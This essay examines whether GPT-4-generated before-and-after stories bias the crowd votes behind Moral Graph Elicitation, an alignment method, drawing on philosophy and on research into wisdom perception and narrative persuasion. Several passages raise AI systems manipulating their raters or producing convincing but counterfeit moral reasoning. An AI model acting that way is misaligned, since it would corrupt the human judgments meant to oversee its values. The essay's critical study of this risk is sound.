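# How before-and-after stories bias crowd judgments of which values are wiser

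## How crowds are asked which values are wiser

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people would, on reflection, want them to do. Part of that work is deciding what the systems should aim at. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have mostly made that decision in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a small group of paid workers compares pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a short list of principles and has a model judge answers against them.

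A few researchers would rather take the target from the public, by asking ordinary people which values are wiser than others. The best-known scheme is Moral Graph Elicitation. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute developed it with a grant from OpenAI and tried it on 500 Americans in 2023.

Voters in the scheme read a transition story, which a language model writes, about someone who used to live by one value and now lives by another. They then answer whether that person became wiser. This answer, called a wisdom judgment, may reflect the two values, the way the story presents them, or both, and a recorded "yes" is not enough to tell which.

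### Why anyone collects wisdom judgments

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to both of the usual methods. The paid workers are few, and it is hard to trace how any one of their comparisons shapes an answer. Constitutional principles can be read in many ways, and the list doesn't settle which one takes priority when two apply. In 2023 Anthropic, another AI company, used the online polling platform Pol.is to let the public help draft a constitution. The statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that such comments are values. Some seem to them more like policies or goals, and two people who upvote the same comment may care about different things.

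They also object to counting votes for better-defined values. They argue that values depend on context, such as whether someone lives alone in a city or in a small town with a family of twelve. People also revise their values as they learn, and an average loses that learning by choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". So they ask voters about the revision itself. If many people think that someone who moved from value A to value B learned something, B can be ranked above A without anyone having to say which value is best overall.

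There was also a hope that the method could help people agree across party lines. In October 2023, when the project was called Democratic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, described many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either.

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the plan the Meaning Alignment Institute published in August 2023, before the trial, warns that companies, parties and armies would each tune models to win their own contests. Those models would lack the scruples that lead a soldier or a fund manager to refuse an order. The plan argues that a model that sometimes refuses needs public backing, which people will give only if they can see their own part in shaping the model. The institute advises against using the method for disputes that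 are only about who wins and who loses.

That first design had no stories. Participants would compare their own value with another from the database and decide whether the other was more comprehensive, so that considering it alone would be enough. By October, stories had been added. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that judging wisdom is hard because they use the word in a specific sense (roughly, that the new value clarifies or balances what mattered in the old one), and that participants managed it "when done in the context of a generated story". They report no votes taken without a story, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the stories helped or steered the voters.

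### From a conversation to a values card

Each participant in the trial first chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to get a ten-year-old to behave when he refuses to do homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant said what ChatGPT should take into account, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked the participant questions.

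The chatbot's questions are meant to find out what participants care about beyond slogans. It can ask what they pay attention to in similar choices, or what good thing a rule exists to protect. If that fails, it can ask about an experience from their own life, or about someone they admire and what that person would notice. GPT-4 uses the replies to write a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of what a person who holds the value attends to when choosing. The items on the list have to matter in themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend, where whether it allows the intimacy you want counts as a value but whether it is open does not. In a short talk that shares the paper's title, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore the top of the card, which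 the model generates, and look at the list.

Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied with it, and 97% got as far as having a card. The paper's one full transcript gives some idea of how much the model contributes even at this stage. The participant opened with "Do what Jesus would want you to do" and called abortion murder. After several rounds of questions, GPT-4 produced a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, then objected that this must not extend to Muslims or Buddhists, since encouraging them in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card concerned only the participant's values. The participant's last reply was "Yes but only with fellow Christians", but the published card does not include that condition.

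New cards then go through a merging step. The system looks for an existing card with a similar list and uses a prompt to check whether the two could be the same value. If so, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Afterwards, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well. The stories use only merged cards.

### How the model writes a story

GPT-4 generates the stories in the background while the process runs. One prompt groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. GPT-4 then uses a chain of further prompts to write a story for a pair of these cards. Each story belongs to a context, a short phrase such as "When motivation is an issue", which is also written by a model.

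Klingefjord and colleagues print one complete run of the chain, on two cards about motivation. "Inspiring Discipline" lists examples of discipline that can inspire, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. These are the intermediate steps, with GPT-4's answers in paraphrase:

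| What the prompt asked for | What GPT-4 answered |
|---|---|
| What both values were really about | The point of instilling discipline was to foster achievement and personal growth |
| What became clearer about the first value | Curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone |
| How "examples of discipline" changed | Inspiring people turn up among the curious too, and they often achieve great things |
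| How "strategies for instilling discipline" changed | Guiding someone towards a passion replaces the strategies |
| How "sense of achievement" changed | Following curiosity can be even more fulfilling than disciplined action |

Every prompt after the first row is worded as if the new value is an improvement on the old one. The model has to state what became clearer about the old value and how each item on the old card changed, so it will produce answers even if nothing became clearer or changed. The published run has no step for considering what the person gave up or whether the move might have been a mistake.

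The paper acknowledges that the chain makes the transitions "seem like plausible gains in wisdom", and that the researchers craft the stories to imply the kind of improvement they have in mind. A footnote concedes that this cannot guarantee that voters use "wiser" in the intended sense, "but it makes it more likely". The researchers want voters to consider whether the new value deals with what mattered in the old one, rather than which value they like, and the story offers a possible answer. They compare this to deliberative democracy, where citizens hear one another's reasons before they vote. The comparison is loose, since citizens in a deliberation normally hear from more than one side, and here voters read only one machine-written narrator's case for the change.

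### The story about discipline and curiosity

The finished story is about 110 words long and written in the first person. The narrator used to believe that discipline was the key to success, stuck to routines, followed role models, and often felt "exhausted and uninspired". Then, during a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy, the narrator's eyes lit up. The narrator went on to read for hours and says, "There was no need for discipline or force". The narrator concludes that curiosity leads to growth and achievement "in a more enjoyable and sustainable way".

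The story adds a good deal that isn't on the two cards. Neither card mentions exhaustion. The discipline card includes a sense of achievement, but in the story the disciplined narrator only strives for achievement and gets tired. The story is more faithful to the curiosity card, whose first item, about eyes lighting up, becomes the narrator's experience almost word for word. The story also adds "force", which it places beside a value whose card mentions inspiring people, and enjoyment, on which the final comparison partly depends.

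Only the narrator endorses the change, and the narrator also describes how the old way felt. The friend is there to talk about astronomy and offers no opinion on the change. A voter who accepts the narrator's account of the facts has very little left to judge.

The story also has a different subject from the value it is meant to support. The value came out of a question about a boy who will not do his homework, and the cards concern how ChatGPT should advise people, but the story is about somebody pursuing a hobby of their own. A "yes" to the story means that curiosity can keep a person at astronomy for an evening, which doesn't settle whether it can keep a reluctant ten-year-old at arithmetic. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October report summarised the example as a story about someone who used to focus on discipline "when parenting", but the version in the later paper has no parent or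 child. This suggests that either another version existed or the summary was loose.

The verdict may still be right. Many people would put curiosity ahead of discipline for an unmotivated child after reading only the two cards, but their votes look the same as those of people whom the tired narrator persuaded.

### The vote, and when it becomes an edge

Each participant voted on three stories, which the system chose because they were close to the participant's own value. The screen showed the story along with both cards. If enough voters agreed, the pair became an edge, which is an arrow from the first value to the one voters judged wiser. Each edge is valid for one context. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

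The two published accounts differ on which answers voters could give. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the options were yes, no and not sure. The October report from the Meaning Alignment Institute lists four: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. With only three options, a voter who thinks the narrator became more foolish and a voter who thinks the narrator merely changed the subject both have to answer no. Yet Klingefjord and colleagues rely on this distinction when they report that participants found neither igniting curiosity nor "fostering a healthy family environment" better than the other, since moving from one to the other would be a shift in focus. Voters could report such a shift directly only with something like the four-answer version. Perhaps the paper simplifies a four-option interface, but neither account mentions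 the other's version.

They also give different rules for drawing an edge. The paper's rule is a bare majority: most participants agree that one value is wiser than the other in that context. The October rule has two tests. The team threw out a pair if a substantial minority thought the arrow should point the other way, and it threw out pairs whose answers had high entropy. Entropy measures how widely answers scatter. If $p_i$ is the share of voters who gave answer $i$, then

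$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and 2 bits when voters split evenly over four answers. The report leaves the exact cut-offs to the project's code.

The rules can disagree. Suppose fifteen people vote on a story, and eight say the person became wiser while seven are unsure. This is an edge under the paper's rule. Under the October rule, the pair passes the direction test because nobody thinks the arrow should be reversed. But its entropy is almost exactly 1 bit, half the maximum, so whether it counts as an edge depends on the entropy cut-off.

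The choice between the rules hardly matters for bias, because both measure agreement among people who have read a story. Even if a story sways every reader for bad reasons, the vote is unanimous, the direction is clear and the entropy is zero.

A natural check would be to reverse the story, so that a narrator who drifts between enthusiasms discovers the satisfactions of routine. It is unclear whether voters in the trial ever saw reversed stories. The October report mentions two "bidirectional edges" that the team eliminated because voters disagreed over which value was wiser. GPT-4 may have written stories in both directions for those two pairs, or some readers of a single story may have answered that the narrator had become less wise. Neither written account describes showing every pair both ways, and the prompts require the order of the two values to be set from the start, so it is safer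 to assume that most pairs were shown only in the direction GPT-4 had picked. A firm answer would have to come from the project's public code repository and data export.

### What the 2023 trial found

The team recruited its 500 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid study volunteers, to match the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues report a final graph of 85 merged values and 100 edges. It had one small cycle, a loop of edges leading from a value back to itself, and they ignored the edges in that loop.

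The Meaning Alignment Institute had earlier given different figures. In October it counted 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider and dropped 2 for disagreement over direction, which leaves at most 69, well short of 100. The share of pairs omitted for unresolved conflict was just under 3% in the October count and about 4% in the paper. A later recount or a lower threshold for "enough votes" might explain the gap, but neither account explains it.

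Few people voted on each edge. Five hundred participants with three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes. If those votes had all been spread evenly over the 100 final edges, each edge would have fifteen voters, and eight would make a majority. The real average must have been lower if any participants dropped out or voted on pairs that never became edges.

"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" takes the near-absence of loops in its graph as a sign that voters share a sense of what is wiser, even on subjects like abortion. Agreement on that scale surprised people, and it may be real. But GPT-4 had already chosen which cards belonged together and, as far as one can tell, which of the two came second. If the model orders values consistently, voters who mostly say yes would also produce a graph with few loops. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how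 often voters rejected a story, especially a bad one. The accounts of the trial mention no deliberately bad stories.

Participants liked the process. In the paper's survey, 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. When the team showed participants their own card in the finished graph between two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. This result is the most relevant to the effect of stories because the question, as described, didn't include one. It is some evidence that most people accepted the ordering when they looked at the cards, but it is weak because they were judging fairness rather than wisdom, had already read three stories, and could see how the crowd had voted.

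### The authors' own doubts

In discussing model bias, Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories depend on GPT-4's ability to make a transition plausible. They write that more work is needed on how far participants can be "swayed one way or another by a convincing story". They suggest that real accounts of changed values from participants' own chats might one day replace the invented stories.

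That concession fits poorly with the paper's claims elsewhere about robustness. The paper calls for a target that outsiders cannot easily manipulate, but its evidence concerns ideological slogans. People who opened the interview with one felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. The paper then presents the voting step as a second safeguard against rhetoric. The "Religious Adherence" card ended up in a branch of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which directs ChatGPT to the individual's own relationship with faith and to personal conscience. The paper counts this as a move away from ideology. One could equally describe it as a move from a strict religious value to a more therapeutic one, along arrows that voters endorsed after GPT-4 had written the case for them. The result would look the same if GPT-4 leaned towards more therapeutic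 values.

The Meaning Alignment Institute stated the problem more sharply in October 2023, in a passage about superintelligence. An AI far more capable than people might propose new values along with the reasoning for them, and people would check the reasoning. For this to work, the reasoning would have to be "hard to counterfeit", so that the AI could not produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. People would still have to be able to check it, and the process would have to prevent a long series of sound-looking steps from leading to a biased or bizarre graph. The passage reappeared in the 2024 paper without these conditions, but it kept the claim that the trial "shows that people can assess the quality" of supposed gains in wisdom. It is hard to see how the trial could show this, because testing whether people can tell good moral reasoning from a convincing imitation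 requires giving them both.

Readers raised related points when the team announced the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, under the title *new paper on aligning ai with human values*. One commenter's biggest question was whether the team had data on how the results change when the process is varied in sensible ways. In another comment, a reader warned that heavily optimising a model for text that people rate highly gives it an incentive to manipulate the raters. That warning was about training on the finished values, but it also applies to the stories, which are meant to make a transition look plausible to a reader.

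### How its authors present the method now

By December 2025, Moral Graph Elicitation had become part of a wider programme. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and the institutions around them, from companies to regulators, need richer descriptions of what people care about than preferences or loose text can supply. Klingefjord and Lowe are among the main contributors. The paper presents the method as a case study, calls the resulting values "robust to distortions", and suggests that moral graphs might one day guide AI agents that act as democratic representatives and respond to new situations without polling anyone. In a podcast interview (*Transcript of EP 325*, the Jim Rutt Show), Edelman describes much of the work as a search for the right "informational basis" for alignment.

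The written summary in the December paper leaves out the stories. In its account, participants "reason about how their values" fit together and judge which of two values a person would be wiser to follow in a given situation. A reader new to the method would not learn from this summary that a language model writes a story for each judgment, or that the method's authors had listed this as a source of bias. Klingefjord's talk also omits the stories. These omissions matter because the meaning of the votes depends on the stories.

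Edelman and colleagues report no new test of the method, but they ask whether it can scale to larger and more diverse populations. In a separate passage on AI assistants, they also ask how anyone could reliably tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation. Their criticism of rival methods is more directly relevant to before-and-after stories. They warn that when people settle what they value in long exchanges with an AI, it becomes hard to tell the preferences they would have reported unprompted from the model's suggestions that they simply accepted. Much the same problem arises when a voter has just read GPT-4's account of why curiosity beats discipline and agrees with it.

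## What "wiser" means, and when a story's influence is a bias

A transition story that changes someone's vote may have misled them, or it may have given them a reason they hadn't thought of. To tell which happened, we need to know what the voters are supposed to be judging.

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" for a particular person and context. The person considers a new value wiser than an old one if, having learned to choose by the new value, they no longer need the old one in that context. They must also have stopped needing it for the right kind of reason, such as that the new value clarified what was really important about the old one, or balanced it adequately with other things that matter.

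The definition depends mostly on that reason, because people also stop needing a value when they change jobs, lose a friend or get tired, and nobody would call that wisdom. The definition also describes the opinion of someone who has learned to live by the new value. Many voters haven't. They are giving an opinion about a fictional person who has, and the resulting edge doesn't include that person.

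### Taylor on correcting errors

The idea of clarifying comes from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. The trial paper takes the term "epistemic gain" from his book *Sources of the Self*. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), Taylor responds to people who think that reason can't settle moral disagreements. His opening example is abortion, which was also one of the trial's three questions. Each side starts from something that seems self-evident to it, and neither can persuade the other. Taylor thinks this looks hopeless only if we expect moral arguments to start from premises that nobody could reject. In practice, people usually start from something the other person already cares about and point out a confusion in it. They claim that moving from X to Y is an improvement, which leaves room for some later Z to improve on Y.

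There are several ways to show that a move is an improvement. The new view may explain why the old one ran into trouble. Aristotelian physicists believed that nothing moves without a mover, and they couldn't say what kept a cannonball going after it left the barrel. Physicists who accepted inertia could explain both the cannonball's motion and why their predecessors couldn't explain it. Or the new view may succeed in a way that defenders of the old one can neither explain nor ignore, as modern science did when it gave people so much power over nature.

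Transition stories are closer to another kind of case, in which the change of view itself removes an error. Someone notices a contradiction, sorts out a confusion or takes in something they had been ignoring, and we trust their new view because of how they reached it. In one of Taylor's examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can do both. Once he sees that he can feel both, he knows that he loves her. In another, Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he half-believes that the eldest child deserves more. When he recognises the belief for what it is, he can't go on holding it, and he regards the change as moral growth.

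Taylor grants that these examples concern one person's own life, and that the confidence in them is often hard to put into words. He extends them to conversation, where a friend can suggest to Joe that he is confusing two things. The argument works if Joe recognises himself in the suggestion. A voter has no such check, because the voter isn't Joe and can't talk to him, and in the trial a language model made Joe up.

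Pete's case shows why the check matters. He now accepts a description of his old behaviour that first came from his parents, who gave it to a social worker. He may have seen through a confused sense of entitlement, as Taylor thinks, or he may have given in to the people he lived with. Anyone deciding between these explanations would want to hear more from Pete.

### Chang on balancing

The other half of the definition, balancing, comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered* (2004), she asks how anyone can weigh considerations that seem to have nothing in common. A hiring committee might find one philosopher more original and another clearer and more sensitive to history, and still decide that the first is better, all things considered. Chang answers that "all things considered" stands in for a more comprehensive value, in this case philosophical talent. Originality, clarity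 and historical sensitivity are parts of that value, and it determines how much each counts. Many such comprehensive values have no name. Chang compares them to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines how the pieces fit, and admits that she can't say what unifies such a value.

Her account fits the trial's definition only loosely, because she is writing about a choice between options at one time and the trial is about a change in someone's life. A committee that cares about philosophical talent still cares about clarity, but a person who has become wiser in the trial's sense no longer needs the old value. Someone can keep the old concern without needing the old value if the new values card covers that concern, as a card on when to put honesty before tact would. In the trial's example pair, however, "Igniting Curiosity" has no item about discipline and competes with it, so the move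 between the two cards counts as a gain in wisdom only if it is a clarification.

Chang also distinguishes between weighing considerations badly and failing to see that one of them is relevant, and readers of stories could make either mistake. A lecturer who runs discussions for his own enjoyment and never notices what the student needs is making the second. That mistake is probably harder for a reader to catch, because nothing in the story draws attention to the omission.

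### The argument for trusting the votes

Klingefjord and colleagues don't lay out their case step by step, but their method needs something like this:

1. When someone really becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, a writer can present the move as the correction of an error.
2. A reader who hasn't made the move can check whether that presentation is right.
3. If most readers say that the person became wiser, their agreement is evidence that the move was a gain.

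An edge in the moral graph would then be evidence that one value is wiser than another. Each step has some support but needs more evidence than the trial provided.

### Opposite converts

It is easy to accept that a writer can present a real gain as a corrected error. The votes also depend on the converse, that a change a writer can convincingly present this way is usually a gain. Taylor's safeguard, which he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, is that if going from X to Y is a gain, nobody can construct a similarly plausible story about going from Y to X. For example, nobody can tell a convincing story in which a physicist learns from Galileo's mistakes and becomes an Aristotelian.

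With values, the reverse story is often easy to write, and sometimes people have lived it. The participant behind the trial's "Religious Adherence" card told the chatbot that she once thought she was pregnant in college, and that she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself". Since then she had "matured in my faith" and stopped being pro-choice. Looking back, she felt that she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions, which is the kind of neglected consideration Taylor has in mind. Another woman might grow up in a strict church, help a friend through an unwanted pregnancy, and say that she matured out of her old certainty. She too would have noticed something she had been ignoring.

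Participants in the trial with similar experience arrived at different values. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which someone mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and these produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations. The paper doesn't report how many of these people had changed their minds, or in which direction.

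One reply is that both women became wiser. Each may have given up a shallow version of her old view for a thoughtful version of the new one, and since Taylor's claims are only comparative, both changes can be improvements. The trial's definition also allows this, because it makes "wiser" relative to a person, but the graph's edges aren't relative to a person. If two people move in opposite directions between the same two values in the same context, the graph can't record both as having become wiser without creating a loop.

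A related difficulty arises even when nobody moves backwards. Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that a genuine change of values could have gone another way. In her example, a child who hates all violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. Either adult could honestly say they had come to understand what that early feeling was about, and a reader who met only one of them would probably accept the account.

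Converts also judge the change by standards they acquired while changing. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and love it. They tell you that life has a purpose it never had before and that they understand reality in a new way. Paul thinks relying on their word alone would be suspect, because their preferences are now those of vampires. The vampires come uncomfortably close to meeting the trial's definition, since they no longer need their human values and believe they have seen something deeper.

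Only some new experiences cause this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes learning what an experience is like from a change in one's core preferences or life goals. Someone who has only learned what an experience is like can still judge the result by their old standard. But if their core preferences change, they may value the outcomes radically differently before and after, as Paul says in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*.

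Paul's argument is about choosing an experience for yourself, not about moral growth, and she accepts that testimony carries some information. Few transition stories are as drastic as her examples, and Taylor has a good answer for the milder ones. Joe already wanted to know whether he loved Anne, so his earlier self would have welcomed the correction. This suggests that a careful voter should look for a reason the person would have accepted before the change. The narrator of the trial's story about discipline and astronomy offers one such reason and one doubtful one. The disciplined narrator wanted achievement, and curiosity supposedly brings it. But the narrator also recommends curiosity as more enjoyable, and the old self wasn't looking for enjoyment.

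### What a reader can check

Readers can ask whether a story's reasons are consistent and whether they match what happens in lives they know. They can't check the facts, because GPT-4 invented them to fit the conclusion. Klingefjord and colleagues still believe that participants could evaluate moral reasoning they had not lived through, but this fits poorly with their argument that values cards are hard to fake. There they say that people become familiar with what a value directs their attention to only by regularly living by it. If so, a voter who has never lived by the new value lacks familiarity that would help in judging it. The trial may have reduced this problem by choosing stories close to each voter's own value, so that many voters had lived by one of the two values, though fewer can have lived by both.

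Removing the story wouldn't solve this, and there is a serious case for keeping it. In an interview with Bohmann and Montero (2014), Taylor says that we often understand a truth as the correction of an earlier mistake, and that in many cases the understanding can't be separated from the process of reaching it. A voter who sees only the two values cards sees two attractive lists and no reason why a person would leave one for the other, so they may simply pick the one they like. Votes without stories therefore aren't a neutral standard. If voters split evenly over the bare cards but 80% favour curiosity after reading the story, the story may have misled them, or they may have learned something from it.

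This defence works best for stories that give the reasons on both sides. The astronomy narrator gives up nothing worth keeping, but Taylor himself expects real gains to involve losses. He thinks extending respect to all human beings was an advance, and that people almost certainly lost some of the goods of closer-knit ways of life.

### What agreement adds

Taylor wouldn't accept agreement as proof that one value is wiser than another. John Stuart Mill defended "higher" pleasures on the ground that the only competent judges, those who had tried both kinds, preferred them. Taylor objects that even these judges' preferences don't show what people ought to value.

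Agreement can still be evidence, provided that it is less common when the move isn't a gain. Let $G$ mean that the move is a gain and $M$ that a majority says it is. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid M)}{P(\text{not } G \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid G)}{P(M \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose half of all candidate moves are real gains, and stories about them win a majority 90% of the time. If stories about bad moves win 20% of the time, a majority raises the probability that the move is a gain from 50% to about 82%. If stories about bad moves win 80% of the time, the probability rises only to about 53%. The trial gives no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

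Even honest agreement may not extend to other cultures. All 500 voters in the trial were Americans, and Taylor warns that people from very different cultures may lack the common ground his kind of argument needs.

### A test for bias

A workable test is this: a feature of a story biases the vote if changing that feature alone, with the values and the reasons fixed, changes the vote. If $s(f)$ is the share of voters who answer "wiser" when the story has feature $f$, and $s(f')$ is the share when $f'$ takes its place, the size of the bias is

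$$s(f) - s(f')$$

It is hard to decide which details of a story count as reasons. The narrator's exhaustion is a reason of sorts, since routines that wear someone out are a poor way to live. But the vote becomes an edge that is supposed to hold for other people, and plenty of disciplined people aren't exhausted. A sensible rule is to count a detail as a reason only if it generally holds for people who live by the value in that context, and to treat everything else as presentation. The exhaustion would then be presentation, and a version with a well-rested narrator would be a fair comparison. Researchers would need to classify borderline details before collecting any votes.

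A positive result shows that a feature moved votes, but not which version produced the better answer. Clear writing, for example, might help voters grasp a good reason they would miss in a muddled version. The test also can't detect a vote that rests on a bad reason.

Suppose a narrator used to tell colleagues the truth about their work. The conversations were long and awkward, and people went home upset. Then, in a busy week, the narrator started giving whichever answer would end the conversation soonest. Meetings got shorter and everyone seemed happier. The narrator realised that honesty had always been about getting on with people, and that easy answers achieved this better.

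The story is lucid and has everything the trial's prompts require: a good that both values share, a clarification of the old value, and a new way of pursuing it. The narrator no longer needs honesty and can say why. But the narrator has traded honesty for convenience. The colleagues can't find out whether their work is any good, and they don't know that they can't. In Taylor's terms, the narrator has started to neglect a consideration instead of rescuing one from neglect. A real gain from the same starting point would be learning to tell the truth kindly, which would preserve what the colleagues need.

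Suppose 70% of voters call this narrator wiser, but only 50% do after a researcher rewrites the story in clumsy prose with the same events and reasons. The lucid prose added 20 percentage points, which is bias. If the clumsy version also gets 70%, the narrator's lead comes from voters accepting a bad argument, not from the prose, and it is just as wrong.

The values cards might help voters resist it. One of the trial paper's sample cards, "Honest Exchange", directs attention to details that give the full picture and to chances for the other person to share what they know. A voter who read that card beside the story might notice that the story no longer mentioned the other person.

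### Whom people call wise

Voters also bring their everyday sense of "wiser," whatever definition the researchers have in mind. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether people in Western countries associate wisdom mainly with thinking or with social and emotional skill as well. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) asked about 2,700 participants to compare themselves and nine other people, including a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a religious person and a 12-year-old. A one-sentence description introduced the scientist, for example, as someone who gathers information about plants, animals and people to make sense of the world. Participants judged how likely each person was to do 19 things when facing a hard choice with no clear right answer, such as thinking logically or caring about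 others' feelings. They also rated how wise each person was.

The answers fell along two dimensions. Reflective orientation covers thinking before acting, looking at an issue in many ways, controlling emotions and applying past experience. Socio-emotional awareness covers humility and attention to feelings and to other people's perspectives. Reflective orientation correlated with the wisdom ratings at 0.47, and socio-emotional awareness at 0.23. When the researchers held reflection constant, people who seemed more socially and emotionally aware generally got lower wisdom ratings. For example, participants thought the teacher was about as reflective as the scientist and more aware of others, yet rated the scientist wiser. The exception was the people rated wisest, who scored high on both dimensions.

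The pattern was fairly stable across regions, although these were convenience samples, and those from the Americas consisted of university students. Ratings of each person's knowledge followed much the same pattern, which suggests that people may not associate "wise" with anything as specific as a value that clarifies or balances an older one.

Participants also rated people as reflective based on very little evidence. They had read only one sentence about each person and had not seen any of them reflect. They consistently rated people of higher social status as more reflective. The two dimensions correlated at 0.69, which Rudnev and colleagues think may be due to a halo effect, where a good overall impression of someone raises their ratings on everything.

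The narrator of a transition story gives readers far more to judge by. Phrases like "I used to believe" and "This made me realize" suggest someone who applies past experience and has reconsidered. Under the trial's definition, sounding reflective isn't enough to count as wiser. It is no reason to prefer curiosity to discipline, and the narrator who gave up honesty sounds reflective too. In someone we know, a reflective manner is at least some evidence of good judgment, because people who think before they act presumably make fewer mistakes. In a generated story it is no evidence of good judgment, because a language model can make any narrator sound reflective, whichever way their values change.

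We don't yet know whether a change in values seems wiser to voters when the narrator sounds reflective. Rudnev and colleagues measured ratings of people, not of changes in their values, and their correlations can't show that sounding reflective causes anyone to seem wiser. A direct experiment would remove the phrases in which the narrator realises things, keep the story's events, values and reasons the same, and check whether the votes change.

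## Absorption in a story and what it does to belief

A transition story could also win votes by absorbing readers so thoroughly that they stop checking it. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation" and have studied it since the 1990s, nearly always with stories much longer than the ones in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial. Nobody seems to have measured it in people voting on which values are wiser, so any estimate of its effect on those votes must rest on experiments about other judgments.

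### What transportation is

The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with part of it for a while and returns somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000) made this comparison measurable in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They define transportation as a process in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on a story's events. Transported readers have less access to what they know about the real world, including facts that contradict the story.

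*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) keeps the earlier definition of absorption but describes attention as rising and falling during a story and peaking at suspenseful points. Absorbed readers also keep thinking about their own lives. Memories that fit the story can strengthen its message, while memories that contradict it may break the absorption and make readers critical.

Someone who weighs a message tests it against other knowledge and opinions, whereas an absorbed reader's mind stays on the story. Green and Brock checked this distinction with a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking, which psychologists use to predict who will scrutinise an argument. Among 274 students, questionnaire scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with absorption. In two of their experiments, the scores also failed to predict how far readers' beliefs agreed with the story. Recruiting voters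 who enjoy thinking more would therefore not obviously reduce the story's effect on their beliefs.

A reader can also be absorbed in a story without liking a character or identifying with one. Identifying with a character means temporarily taking on their goals and point of view. These responses often occur together, but a writer can change one without changing the others. Green and Appel cite a small meta-analysis of 16 health-promotion studies in which readers identified more with first-person narrators than with characters described in the third person, but were not significantly more transported. The trial's published story has a first-person narrator.

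Good style doesn't guarantee absorption. Green and Appel describe an experiment in which Koopman rewrote a chapter of a literary novel without its metaphors, sound patterns and unusual grammar. Readers found the plain version less striking but were just as transported. Events may matter more. Green and Brock rewrote a gripping story about a little girl's murder in a shopping mall so that a clown blowing bubbles gives her a fit of giggles instead. The length and much of the imagery stayed the same, but average transportation fell from 73.9 to 62.3 on a scale from 15 to 105.

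### How absorption might change a belief

Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers argue back less. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and need effort to reject it. An absorbed reader has little wish to stop and make that effort. Stories are also hard to argue with because they tend to imply their claims without stating them. In the trial's story, for example, the case against discipline is mostly one person's exhaustion, which a reader can hardly dispute.

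Vivid imagery may also make a story feel like the reader's own experience, and people form strong attitudes from direct experience. Readers become attached to the protagonist and may then give more weight to the protagonist's beliefs. The audience for an advertisement usually knows who is trying to persuade them, but a fiction writer can invent a likeable source inside the story, as GPT-4 did when it wrote the narrator who gave up discipline for astronomy.

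### Green and Brock's four experiments

Green and Brock measured transportation with 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Eleven are general, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended". The other four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or places. The reader's score is the sum of the ratings, after reversing those for some items, such as one about the reader's mind wandering.

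In the first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story adapted from a bestseller about how people die. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. One group's copy looked like a newspaper report and the other's like a magazine short story. The students then answered questions about things the story implies but never argues, such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised.

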